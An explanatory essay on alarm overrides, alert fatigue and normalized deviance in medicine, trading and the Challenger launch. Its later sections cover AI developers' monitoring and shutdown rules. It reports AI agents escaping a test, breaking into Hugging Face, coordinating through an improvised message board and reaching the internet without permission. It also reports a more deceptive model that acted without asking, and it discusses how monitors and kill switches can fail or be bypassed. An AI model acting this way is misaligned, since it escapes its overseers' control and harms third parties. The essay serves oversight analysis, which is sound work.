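When a doctor enters a prescription, the hospital's software checks it against the patient's recorded allergies, test results and other drugs. If it finds a conflict, it shows a warning, which the doctor can usually dismiss by picking a reason from a list. In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) reviewed 44 studies of warnings that two drugs may interact badly, and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of these warnings. Rates in individual studies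 ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

A high override rate does not prove the doctors were wrong, since a patient may have taken both drugs together for years without trouble. To find out, researchers ask pharmacists or doctors to read the patients' records and judge each override. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) compared 23 studies and found that reviewers approved from 29.4% to 100% of the overrides. The share was at least 63% for allergy warnings and ranged from zero to 95% for drug interactions. Each research team wrote its own criteria for a good override, which probably explains part of that spread.

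One of the larger studies, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, covers primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. Between 2009 and 2011 their software produced 24,849 drug interaction warnings, and prescribers accepted 40% of them. Reviewers checked 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, and judged 68.2% appropriate. The rest exposed patients to dangers such as a sharp fall in blood pressure.

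Allergy warnings have even higher override rates. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, counted 101,492 of them in 2023 at one hospital in Birmingham, Alabama, or about 278 a day. Prescribers overrode 98.9%, often with good reason. Only 9.7% of the warnings concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest concerned a related drug. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the prescribed drug.

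But the prescribers also overrode 98.5% of the warnings about potentially life-threatening reactions, compared with 98.9% for milder ones. If they had read each warning, the two rates would presumably differ more. Doctors at the hospital told the researchers that they often expect a false warning and pick a meaningless reason for overriding it, such as the default. The researchers did not judge individual overrides or measure harm, so their figures cannot show how many patients the overrides harmed.

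Few studies measure harm. Only five of those that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed looked at clinical outcomes. In an intensive care study that Poly and colleagues reviewed, adverse drug events followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 of every 100 appropriate ones. Inappropriate overrides may be more common among sicker patients, so the overrides themselves may not account for the whole sixfold difference.

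Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, combined eight studies with 43,413 patients that compared care with and without interaction warnings. The warnings roughly doubled the odds that a prescriber would change an order. The fall in harmful interactions was small enough to be due to chance, and the researchers found no significant difference in deaths. Perhaps most of these warnings concern risks that seldom lead to injury, so ignoring them does little harm, or perhaps they would prevent injuries if doctors took them seriously. The studies cannot show which explanation is right.

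Infusion pumps have soft limits, which staff can override, and hard limits, which they cannot. In *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026), who all work for the pump maker Baxter, analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions from 2014 to 2020. Staff overrode 96.4% of the 3.8 million soft-limit alerts. They changed the pump's settings after an alert about 426,000 times. Hard limits accounted for 68% of those changes but only about 7% of the alerts, partly because the researchers counted every hard-limit alert as a correction. The researchers had no patient records, so they could not judge whether an override was right or whether anyone was harmed.

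A smaller study, *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* (Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues, 2026), examined 35,738 infusions at a university hospital in Bogotá in 2023, with 9,995 overrides and 5,589 hard-limit blocks. The blocked entries included midazolam, a sedative, at 200 milligrams an hour when the limit was 15, and noradrenaline, which raises blood pressure, at 350 times the limit. Both were presumably typing errors. Staff ran a third of the infusions in the pumps' basic mode, which has no drug limits, so a similar error there would have gone through.

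### Why most alarms are false

Alert fatigue sets in when people see so many false or trivial warnings that they stop responding properly to the real ones. Even an accurate monitor can cause it if dangerous events are rare.

Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 events, of which 1 in 1,000 is dangerous. It catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

- 100 events are dangerous, and the monitor flags 99 of them.
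- 99,900 events are harmless, and the monitor flags 999 of them.
- Of the 1,098 alarms, 99 are real, or about 9%.

A monitor can classify 99% of events correctly and still raise ten false alarms for every real one. A perfect operator would then override about 91% of its alarms. An override rate of 90% therefore doesn't show whether an operator is careful or careless, since one who dismissed nine alarms in ten at random would have the same rate.

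| Share of events that are dangerous | Dangerous events caught | Harmless events wrongly flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 1% | 50% |

Making the monitor more sensitive barely changes the share of alarms that are real, while cutting false alarms raises it a great deal. This can even justify missing some dangerous events. Suppose that when 9% of alarms are real, staff properly examine only one alarm in ten. They then find about 10 of the 100 dangerous events. A cruder monitor that catches only 80% of the dangerous events, but wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, produces about 180 alarms, of which 44% are real. If staff properly examine nine in ten of those, they find 72 dangerous events. The two rates of attention are invented, and the result depends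 on them, but the Alabama figures suggest that the first is plausible.

An independent second check also helps. If another monitor of the same accuracy tests the 1,098 alarms, it confirms 98 of the real ones and about 10 of the false ones, so 91% of the confirmed alarms are real. The operator in the earlier example made this kind of check when she compared gauge A with gauge B. The method fails if the same fault can affect both monitors.

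### 711 warnings and one click

Traders also work with hard and soft limits. On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London business wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of a share index instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, which made the order worth $444 billion.

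The trader checked one field that should have shown the total value. The price feed behind it was down, and the software had substituted a price of −1, so the field read −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total.

At 8:56 a.m. a single pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Of these warnings, 65 were hard blocks, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which is responsible for the soundness of large banks. The trader dismissed the other 646, which were soft, by clicking "Override soft warnings". One soft warning was meant to catch baskets of shares worth more than $100 million, but without market data it showed only that the value was missing. A second pop-up showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

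| What happened to the basket | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard limits stopped part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trading system rejected part, for missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended part after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| The rest stayed live until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

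The trader noticed a strange position at 9:07 and cancelled the order at 9:10. By then the system had sold $1.4 billion of shares in 13 countries. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside Britain was just over 4% below its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority £33.9 million, each after a 30% discount for settling.

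Automatic controls held back most of the money, while the alerts that relied on staff to react achieved nothing. The system sent 284 alerts about oversized orders to a desk that was covering for colleagues on leave, and the desk did not escalate them. A second team's monitoring system filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed about the matter at 9:31, twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

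The London desk had no hard limit on the total value of a basket. The New York desk had used one since 2013, and by 2022 it was $4 billion. The same limit in London would have stopped the whole order, and Citigroup added it there eleven days after the error. That limit would allow a mistake sixty times the size of the intended order, so the bank still depends on soft warnings to catch errors of that size.

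### How an exception becomes normal

Citigroup had also left a loosened limit in place. One of its automatic controls suspends trading in a share whose price has moved too far since the trader placed the order. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed the new threshold until after the error, 26 months later. The FCA found that the control would have suspended more of the orders at 5%.

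The change may well have been sensible in March 2020, but it lasted because nobody had to decide on it again. This kind of drift is harder to see than a dismissed alarm because no single day's decision looks reckless. The best-known example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

The space shuttle's two booster rockets came in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the burning gas inside. The second ring was a backup. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that neither NASA nor Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings. When flights came back with scorched rings, both raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable. In December 1982 NASA stopped counting the second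 ring as a dependable backup but kept flying the shuttle.

In June 1985 engineers opened a nozzle joint from an April flight. The first ring had never sealed, and gas had eroded it by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the maximum the engineers' model predicted for a ring that seals. The backup ring had held but was also damaged. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, placed a "launch constraint" on the shuttle. Under Marshall's definition, such a problem constrained every launch until engineers had solved it or had sufficient reason to think it would not recur on that flight.

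Mulloy waived the constraint for every launch that followed, six times in a row before Challenger's last flight. He told the Commission that a constraint meant presenting the data at the review before each flight and showing that the damage was within past experience. He also pointed to a change in the leak test. Engineers thought putty in the joint had hidden the bad ring during a test at 100 pounds per square inch, so they raised the pressure to 200, which would blow through the putty and expose a ring that did not seal. But a briefing in August 1985 noted that the rings eroded where gas had found paths through the putty, and that leak tests could create such paths. The higher test pressure may therefore have added to the damage. Two flights that autumn came back with eroded nozzle seals.

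Six safe flights were poor evidence that the seventh would be safe. Even with a 1 in 10 chance of disaster on each flight, six flights in a row would all have ended safely 53% of the time.

The day before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F (12°C) because cold rubber seals slowly, but the company's managers overruled them. At lift-off it was 36°F (2°C), according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The joint that failed was a field joint, between two segments of the rocket, but the constraint covered only the nozzle joint. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked Mulloy why he had not also put a constraint on the field joint, since the engineers had used the same kind of analysis for both. He answered that until then the first ring in the field joints had always sealed, despite some erosion.

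### Did the managers break the rules?

NASA's rules required project managers to report launch constraints to the programme manager's level, but the Commission found that this had not happened. Neither the programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, nor Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at headquarters, knew of the constraint or its six waivers when they reviewed Challenger for launch. Mulloy testified that he had told everyone, but the Commission noted that the review papers for the flight did not mention the seals. It concluded that Aldrich and Moore would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts.

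The sociologist Diane Vaughan began her research on the Challenger accident expecting to confirm that managers had broken rules to keep to a schedule. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) describes comparing the three most controversial violations in the Commission's report with NASA's own procedures and finding that all three actions complied. Using a collection of more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, she concluded that the accident came from "mistake, not misconduct". *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of her work by the consultancy Aerossurance, gives the waivers as an example. A NASA waiver was a formal procedure with a technical justification, but members of the Commission thought it meant that Mulloy had simply brushed the requirement aside.

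Vaughan called this pattern the "normalization of deviance". Each time the rings came back damaged, engineers and managers analysed the damage, found a reason to think it tolerable, and flew again. After that, they treated damage on the next flight as within experience. Outsiders looking back saw a series of violations, but the people inside thought they were working carefully and by the book. In a passage from her book that appears in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, Vaughan argues that the attention to rule-breaking managers hid the part engineers played in reaching this shared view.

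Her evidence on the rules is probably better than the Commission's, because she spent years on a question that was one of many for them. But the Commission's complaint still stands, because Mulloy could have followed every procedure for waiving a constraint and still left the people who approved the launch uninformed about it. The disagreement matters for anyone designing a system of overrides, because stricter enforcement would help only if managers broke good rules. If they followed the rules, the fault lay in rules that let one man impose a constraint and then waive it as often as he liked. Chernobyl's procedures had a similar fault, since they permitted most of the bypasses on the night of the accident.

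### Fewer and better warnings

The evidence for this remedy is stronger than for any of the others, though most of it covers what prescribers do and little of it covers whether patients fare better. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examines a narrowly targeted warning that appears only when a prescriber orders a common type of painkiller for a patient whose genetic test shows that the body clears such drugs slowly. From 2020 to 2024 the warning appeared 2,361 times, and prescribers accepted it 63% of the time. The yearly acceptance rate stayed between 60% and 66%, with no sign that prescribers were tiring of the warning. However, they accepted it only 40% of the time when the patient had taken such painkillers before.

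Grading warnings by severity also seems to help. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital that used three levels. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 1% (517 of 52,146). The differences partly reflect what each level lets a doctor do. But reminders made up 42% of all alerts and stopped so few prescriptions that the hospital could remove them and lose little.

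At the Alabama hospital, Masud and colleagues estimate that 52% to 70% of allergy warnings are candidates for removal because the patient has had the drug before. The lower figure is safer because it counts only patients who received the drug after the allergy was recorded. For some of the others, the earlier dose may have caused the reaction. The hospital has not tested removing these warnings. Doing so might also take time to work, since prescribers overrode 98.8% of the warnings even when the patient had no record of taking the drug.

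*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* gives a second-hand account of a medical centre that cut its warnings. Each admission had produced 48 on average, and reviewers judged 92% of them insignificant. The centre removed three-quarters of the warnings, and prescribers' acceptance of warnings improved, though the account doesn't say by how much. If the centre removed only insignificant warnings, the share that were significant rose from 8% to about a third.

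### Reasons and second approvers

Many hospitals already require a reason for each override, but the reasons are often uninformative. In Alabama, 42.8% were "Interaction noted, will take precautions" and 29.1% were "Chart Review: No action". O'Sullivan and colleagues found that "Will monitor" and similar phrases reveal little about why clinicians override interaction warnings. A menu makes it easy to give a reason without thinking. Reasons would be more useful if a reviewer could check them, for example by seeing whether anyone ordered the blood test that "Will monitor" implies. Hospitals could also require reasons only for the rare overrides that matter, because one person is unlikely to write 278 thoughtful explanations a day.

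The evidence for requiring a second approver comes more from accidents than from trials. The decision to launch Challenger had no second approver without a stake in the schedule. The Commission found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference on the eve of the launch. How much a second approver helps depends on how independently they judge. If two people each miss one bad override in ten and judge separately, they both miss one in a hundred. If the second agrees with the first without checking nine times out of ten, they both miss about one in eleven, hardly better than one person alone.

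At hospital drug cabinets, a pharmacist normally checks a prescription before a nurse can take the drug out, but nurses can override the check when a patient needs the drug urgently. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on these cabinets, describes staff using the override in non-urgent cases too, partly because of queues at the cabinet and confusion about when an override is allowed. One proposal is to permit overrides only for stated medical reasons, which would also show the hospital why nurses need them. Faster prescribing might remove some of the need.

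### Expiry dates and counts

An expiry date would have forced Citigroup staff to review the 15% threshold. If the looser limit had lapsed every 90 days, they would have had to renew it eight times before the error, and markets had calmed long before the last of those renewals. But this is only one case, and the Challenger waivers are a counterexample. Each waiver expired after a single flight, and the same manager renewed it on much the same grounds. An expiry date probably also needs a different person to approve each renewal, or a rule that the argument must get stronger each time.

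An organisation can base that rule on a count of exceptions. Suppose each waiver carries a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, and the organisation will accept a total risk of 3% before senior people must decide. It would reach that limit after three waivers. At NASA, such a rule would have sent Mulloy's constraint to Moore after the third waiver, when there were still three more flights before Challenger's last.

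Override counts can also expose faulty warnings. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that told doctors to verify a new patient's home medicines. It appeared whenever doctors opened the task before the pharmacists had finished their part, so the hospital needed to change the trigger, and lecturing the doctors would not have helped. A rule sending every warning with an override rate above 95% to a committee would have caught all of the main drug classes in the Alabama figures, so the committee would do better to start with opioids, which produced more than half the warnings.

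There is little direct evidence that a count changes what people decide. Souza and colleagues could not tell whether hospitals had used their pump data to improve the limits. In August 1985, NASA headquarters heard a detailed briefing that listed every earlier case of seal damage and concluded that it was safe to keep flying. A forced review that autumn might have reached the same conclusion. The count would have had more force if reaching the set number had grounded the shuttle until the review was finished, just as Citigroup's suspended orders stayed suspended while nobody was attending to them.

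## What shutdown rules do AI developers use now?

In August 2026, OpenAI adopted a default for its own research similar to the one that held Citigroup's suspended orders. If staff can't show within half an hour that a serious enough alarm is false, they are supposed to stop the work.

The rule covers models that OpenAI is still training or testing. Much of that work is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training adjusts it towards whatever scored well. Many tasks let the model run code or send commands to other computers, so a model that is good at hacking can do damage before its release. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI changed its rules as a result.

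### Thirty minutes to clear an alarm

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. The detectors pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which search the model's actions and available reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting the activity.

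If the activity looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, the alert gets the highest priority and pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

This monitoring is required for reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, with any model at least as capable as Sol, one of OpenAI's earlier models. It covers all tool use by Astra, which OpenAI was then preparing for release. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the monitored models' computing use.

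The 30 minutes work like a reactor's allowed time. When a reactor's pressure is too high, the crew has 15 minutes to bring it down, and the gauge shows whether they have succeeded. OpenAI's staff instead have to settle a question of fact within their 30 minutes, and if they are still unsure at the end, the answer counts as "stop".

On 27 June, weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, a security tool warned OpenAI of suspicious activity. Responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. A month earlier, an internal team had seen an agent using the board and other agents reaching the internet without permission.

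The on-call staff seem to have asked whether they had a good enough reason to stop. The August rule would have required them to prove that the activity was harmless, which they probably could not have done in half an hour.

Suppose the monitors raise 100 highest-priority alerts in a year and 5 of them are real. Within 30 minutes, staff prove that 60 are false and confirm that 2 are real. They remain unsure about the other 38, of which 3 are real. (All these figures are invented.)

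| Rule | Activities stopped | Real dangers stopped | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop only if staff confirm the danger | 2 | 2 of 5 | 0 |
| Stop unless staff prove the alarm false | 40 | 5 of 5 | 35 |

The second rule stops three more real dangers but adds 35 needless pauses. It is worth having if missing one danger does more harm than about twelve needless pauses. A pause wastes expensive computing time, but a company can usually resume a training run from a saved copy, so twelve pauses are probably minor compared with one break-in.

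The rule also helps people with doubts like those of the Hope Creek supervisor who wanted an oil sample. A doubt that nobody can resolve is enough to stop the run, and a colleague who wants to continue must produce the evidence.

OpenAI named three teams in the rule but no individual who must give the order, and it did not explain what happens if the teams disagree. The word "conclusively" sets a strict standard, but OpenAI's own staff apply it under time pressure, and researchers may want their run to finish.

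The monitors can also be wrong. They rely partly on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Research by the AI developer Anthropic and others has found that this reasoning does not always reflect what drives a model's behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged the problem and said the company had designed its training to minimise the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

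### 20 September 2026

Less than five weeks after OpenAI announced the rule, a model in training gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have. Infobae's *Todos piden un botón para apagar la IA* (2026) gives the times from OpenAI's report.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:50 | The model gains limited internet access |
| 10:02 | The monitoring system raises its highest-priority alert |
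| 10:05 | A human reviewer sees the alert |
| 10:32 | Thirty minutes have passed since the alert, and the run is still going |
| 12:34 | Staff stop the run by hand |

The monitoring was quick, but an automatic stop that should have ended the run did not work. OpenAI said this led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

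The confusion is understandable. In a plant with a working trip, if nothing has tripped, that is good evidence that the pressure is below 95 bar. Staff who expected an automatic stop may likewise have assumed that the run could not be very dangerous because it had not been stopped. But the trip was broken, so its failure to act was not evidence that the run was safe.

The 30-minute rule was written for this kind of doubt, yet the run continued for about two hours past the deadline. A deadline can be missed if somebody has to act to enforce it. A timer, like those AIChE recommends for bypasses, would have stopped the run at 10:32 unless somebody had recorded a reason to let it continue.

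OpenAI rated the episode as much less serious than the earlier ones, so the delay seems to have done little harm.

### Cutting off the output

On 9 November OpenAI announced a new way to stop its research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that covers all research inference, which means running a model to produce output. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) goes through the process:

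1. A researcher starts a job. The job registers with Control Room, which gives it an identifier and links it to an approved safety case.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine asks Control Room whether the job may continue, and produces output only if the answer is yes.
4. If a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the identifier as stopped, and the engine refuses the job's next request.

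This does not depend on the job's own code. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI chose this design because many teams write research code and change it often, which makes it a poor place for a critical protection. The engines are more uniform and have far fewer code paths. Similarly, the vessel's trip closes the feed valve and doesn't need each machine in the plant to switch itself off.

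An agent needs model output for every step, so blocking that output prevents new steps. The job's code keeps running, though, so a program the model launched before the stop might also keep running, and the job's isolation would have to contain it.

The stop takes up to 35 seconds because the system caches permissions briefly to cope with the volume of requests. A job can presumably keep running on a cached permission until it expires. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, a model could write 3,500 more tokens in that time, or several pages of text. OpenAI says it is working to cut the delay to zero.

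Control Room is also fail-closed. If a fault or an attack keeps an engine from getting an answer from it, the engine refuses the request. This already applied to research on OpenAI's most advanced models when it was announced, and the company expected to extend it to the rest within days, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*.

However, a single outage can halt all that research at once. Researchers who lose a day's work this way have a motive to bypass the check, as plant operators do with a troublesome trip. OpenAI continuously checks for engines that skip the authorisation step. Models that the public uses, such as those behind ChatGPT, run on separate infrastructure with its own way to take a model offline.

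Control Room's 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitor gives the order. If the alert takes OpenAI's full 30-minute target and staff use all of their 30 minutes, the stop comes after an hour and 35 seconds, and Control Room accounts for 1% of the delay. In September the decision took two and a half hours, so a faster switch would not have helped much.

Stopping a run without waiting for a person to decide would help far more, and monitoring systems can now do this in some cases. OpenAI's November statement on managing risk says that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). For that one event, the company has replaced an alarm with an automatic stop, which would have ended the September run before 10:03. But the September run was also supposed to stop automatically,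 so the new mechanism needs regular testing, as a shutdown valve does when it has stood open for a year.

### What OpenAI has not published

CIOL notes that OpenAI has released no figures on how often Control Room has stopped a job or how many of those stops followed false alerts. OpenAI also has not published independent tests of the system's performance or an independent assessment showing that it cannot be bypassed.

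Without the counts, outsiders cannot estimate how often a shutdown system misses real trouble or stops jobs needlessly. If Control Room stopped no jobs in a quarter, the models may have behaved well, or the monitors may have missed what they did. If it stopped 500, the monitors may be catching real trouble, or they may be so sensitive that staff will soon ignore them. Outsiders would especially benefit from knowing how many alerts staff cleared within the 30 minutes and how many of those later proved real. By comparison, a US reactor owner must phone the NRC within four hours of an unplanned trip from power.

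METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that evaluate AI safety, said on 23 October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*.

The safety cases are also at an early stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. Six weeks later, Control Room required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. Those safety cases are probably much less detailed than a reactor's safety analysis.

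### Four pauses and their restarts

OpenAI stopped some of its own work at least four times between July and September 2026.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | How the work restarted |
|---|---|---|
| July, early internal use | Staff access to a model trained for very long tasks | Limited access, after new tests and a new monitor |
| July, after the Hugging Face break-in | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | One workload at a time, some only after changes |
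| August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | With smaller runs first; the largest planned run stayed on hold |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | With no live internet access during training |

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model failed in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI then built a monitor that watches a whole working session and can pause it. The staff member using the model reviews the pause and may let the session continue if the monitor was wrong. This resembles a soft limit on an infusion pump, because the person who can dismiss the warning is the one whose work it interrupts. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier sessions in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably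 more of the bad actions, and staff judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The replay could not show how carefully users will check pauses after they have seen many of them.

The August pause followed two events, the break-in and a finding about Astra. On 7 August OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached Critical, the top capability level for hacking in its safety policy. It then paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI acted without proof that the model was dangerous, so the burden of proof fell the same way as in the 30-minute rule.

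OpenAI paused training in September because an assumption in its safety case proved false. The safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The monitoring worked, but the model did reach the internet. Similarly, a reactor that runs above its assumed starting pressure no longer meets the assumptions of its safety analysis.

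Before restarting, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and do more red-teaming, which means attacking its own systems to find weaknesses. It also decided never to resume training the model involved. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI's testing agents found weaknesses in almost all of the few outside services it had kept connected for purposes such as logging and authentication. The company patched its software, tightened its network restrictions and cut off internet access during frontier training.

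OpenAI chose the conditions, ran the tests and decided on 1 October that it had passed them, whereas the NRC decides whether a reactor can restart after breaching a safety limit. OpenAI had a strong reason to be satisfied early because each day of the September pause delayed its most valuable products. It does seem to have done more than it promised, since it could have fixed the one gap and kept the other connections, but outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's own account of this.

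At about the same time, OpenAI made the more ordinary decision to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests, the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to continue without asking permission. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business. The team had time to weigh the test results, and the model was not doing anything dangerous in the meantime.

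### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic responded to OpenAI's August pause by saying that its own safeguards prevent the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Even if the safeguards are good, this is a weak reason to do without a stop rule, because the rule is meant for when prevention fails. Business Standard noted in October that Anthropic has disclosed cases in which its models took unsanctioned actions on other organisations' systems.

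Anthropic has also delayed work, postponing pre-training of its new frontier models by six weeks. Pre-training is the first and longest stage of building a model. Anthropic said the delay had nothing to do with any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

Anthropic had agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities in a model, but in February 2026 it "dialed back that language", according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Under Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, the company would pause further development or deployment, or add other precautions, if a model reached a warning level before the right protections were ready.

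Such commitments apply to a whole model and take effect over weeks or months, so they do not help an engineer who gets an alert and has 30 minutes to decide whether to stop a run.

### When a rival takes more risk

Company policies on dangerous capabilities also contain exceptions, and the best known concerns competition. OpenAI's policy is called the Preparedness Framework. A model at its High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development as well. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before it does so, OpenAI has promised to:

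- confirm rigorously that the risks have really changed;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

This is an incomplete form of authorised deviation because OpenAI's clause has a rough ceiling but no end date. A loosened requirement could stay in place after the reason for it has gone, as Citigroup's 15% threshold did.

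The company itself gives the approval. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. An adjustment would presumably follow the same route. By contrast, a reactor owner that wants the NRC to overlook a requirement has to persuade people who earn nothing from the plant's output.

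The clause has a reasonable argument behind it. If a careless rival has already released a dangerous system, a careful company that holds back alone may protect nobody and lose its influence over how the industry develops. But each company can pass the risk test while the total risk keeps growing. If the rival's release raises the yearly chance of a disaster from 0.1% to 1%, and each further company that loosens its safeguards adds 0.1 percentage points, each can call its own addition small, but ten of them would double the chance to 2%. NASA's managers came to accept scorched O-rings in a similar way.

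Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar clause. If a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own, but it would acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate.

If OpenAI uses its clause to relax its requirements, it must announce the change publicly. In August 2026 it tightened them instead. It did not cite any rival's conduct as a reason to relax them, though it later complained that its pause had hurt its competitive position and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

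The framework that contains the clause is changing. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations. OpenAI said in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). In August it said it would revise the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release.

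Unlike the exception clause, the second document has OpenAI record why it accepts the risk from a model and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning may no longer hold. If OpenAI had written "acceptable while the model cannot reach the internet", for example, staff would have known at 10:02 on 20 September that the acceptance had lapsed. The document applies mainly to released models, and to some internal uses, so it might not have covered that run.

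By the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were proposing shared limits that would reduce the need for an exception. Every company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models passed a set level of capability, so that careful companies would not fall behind. Altman and Brockman left open how to enforce this. They prefer to start by measuring capability with perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. According to InfoCom, Pachocki conceded that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become considerably more dangerous without its score passing the limit.

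## What do laws and bills require for stopping AI systems?

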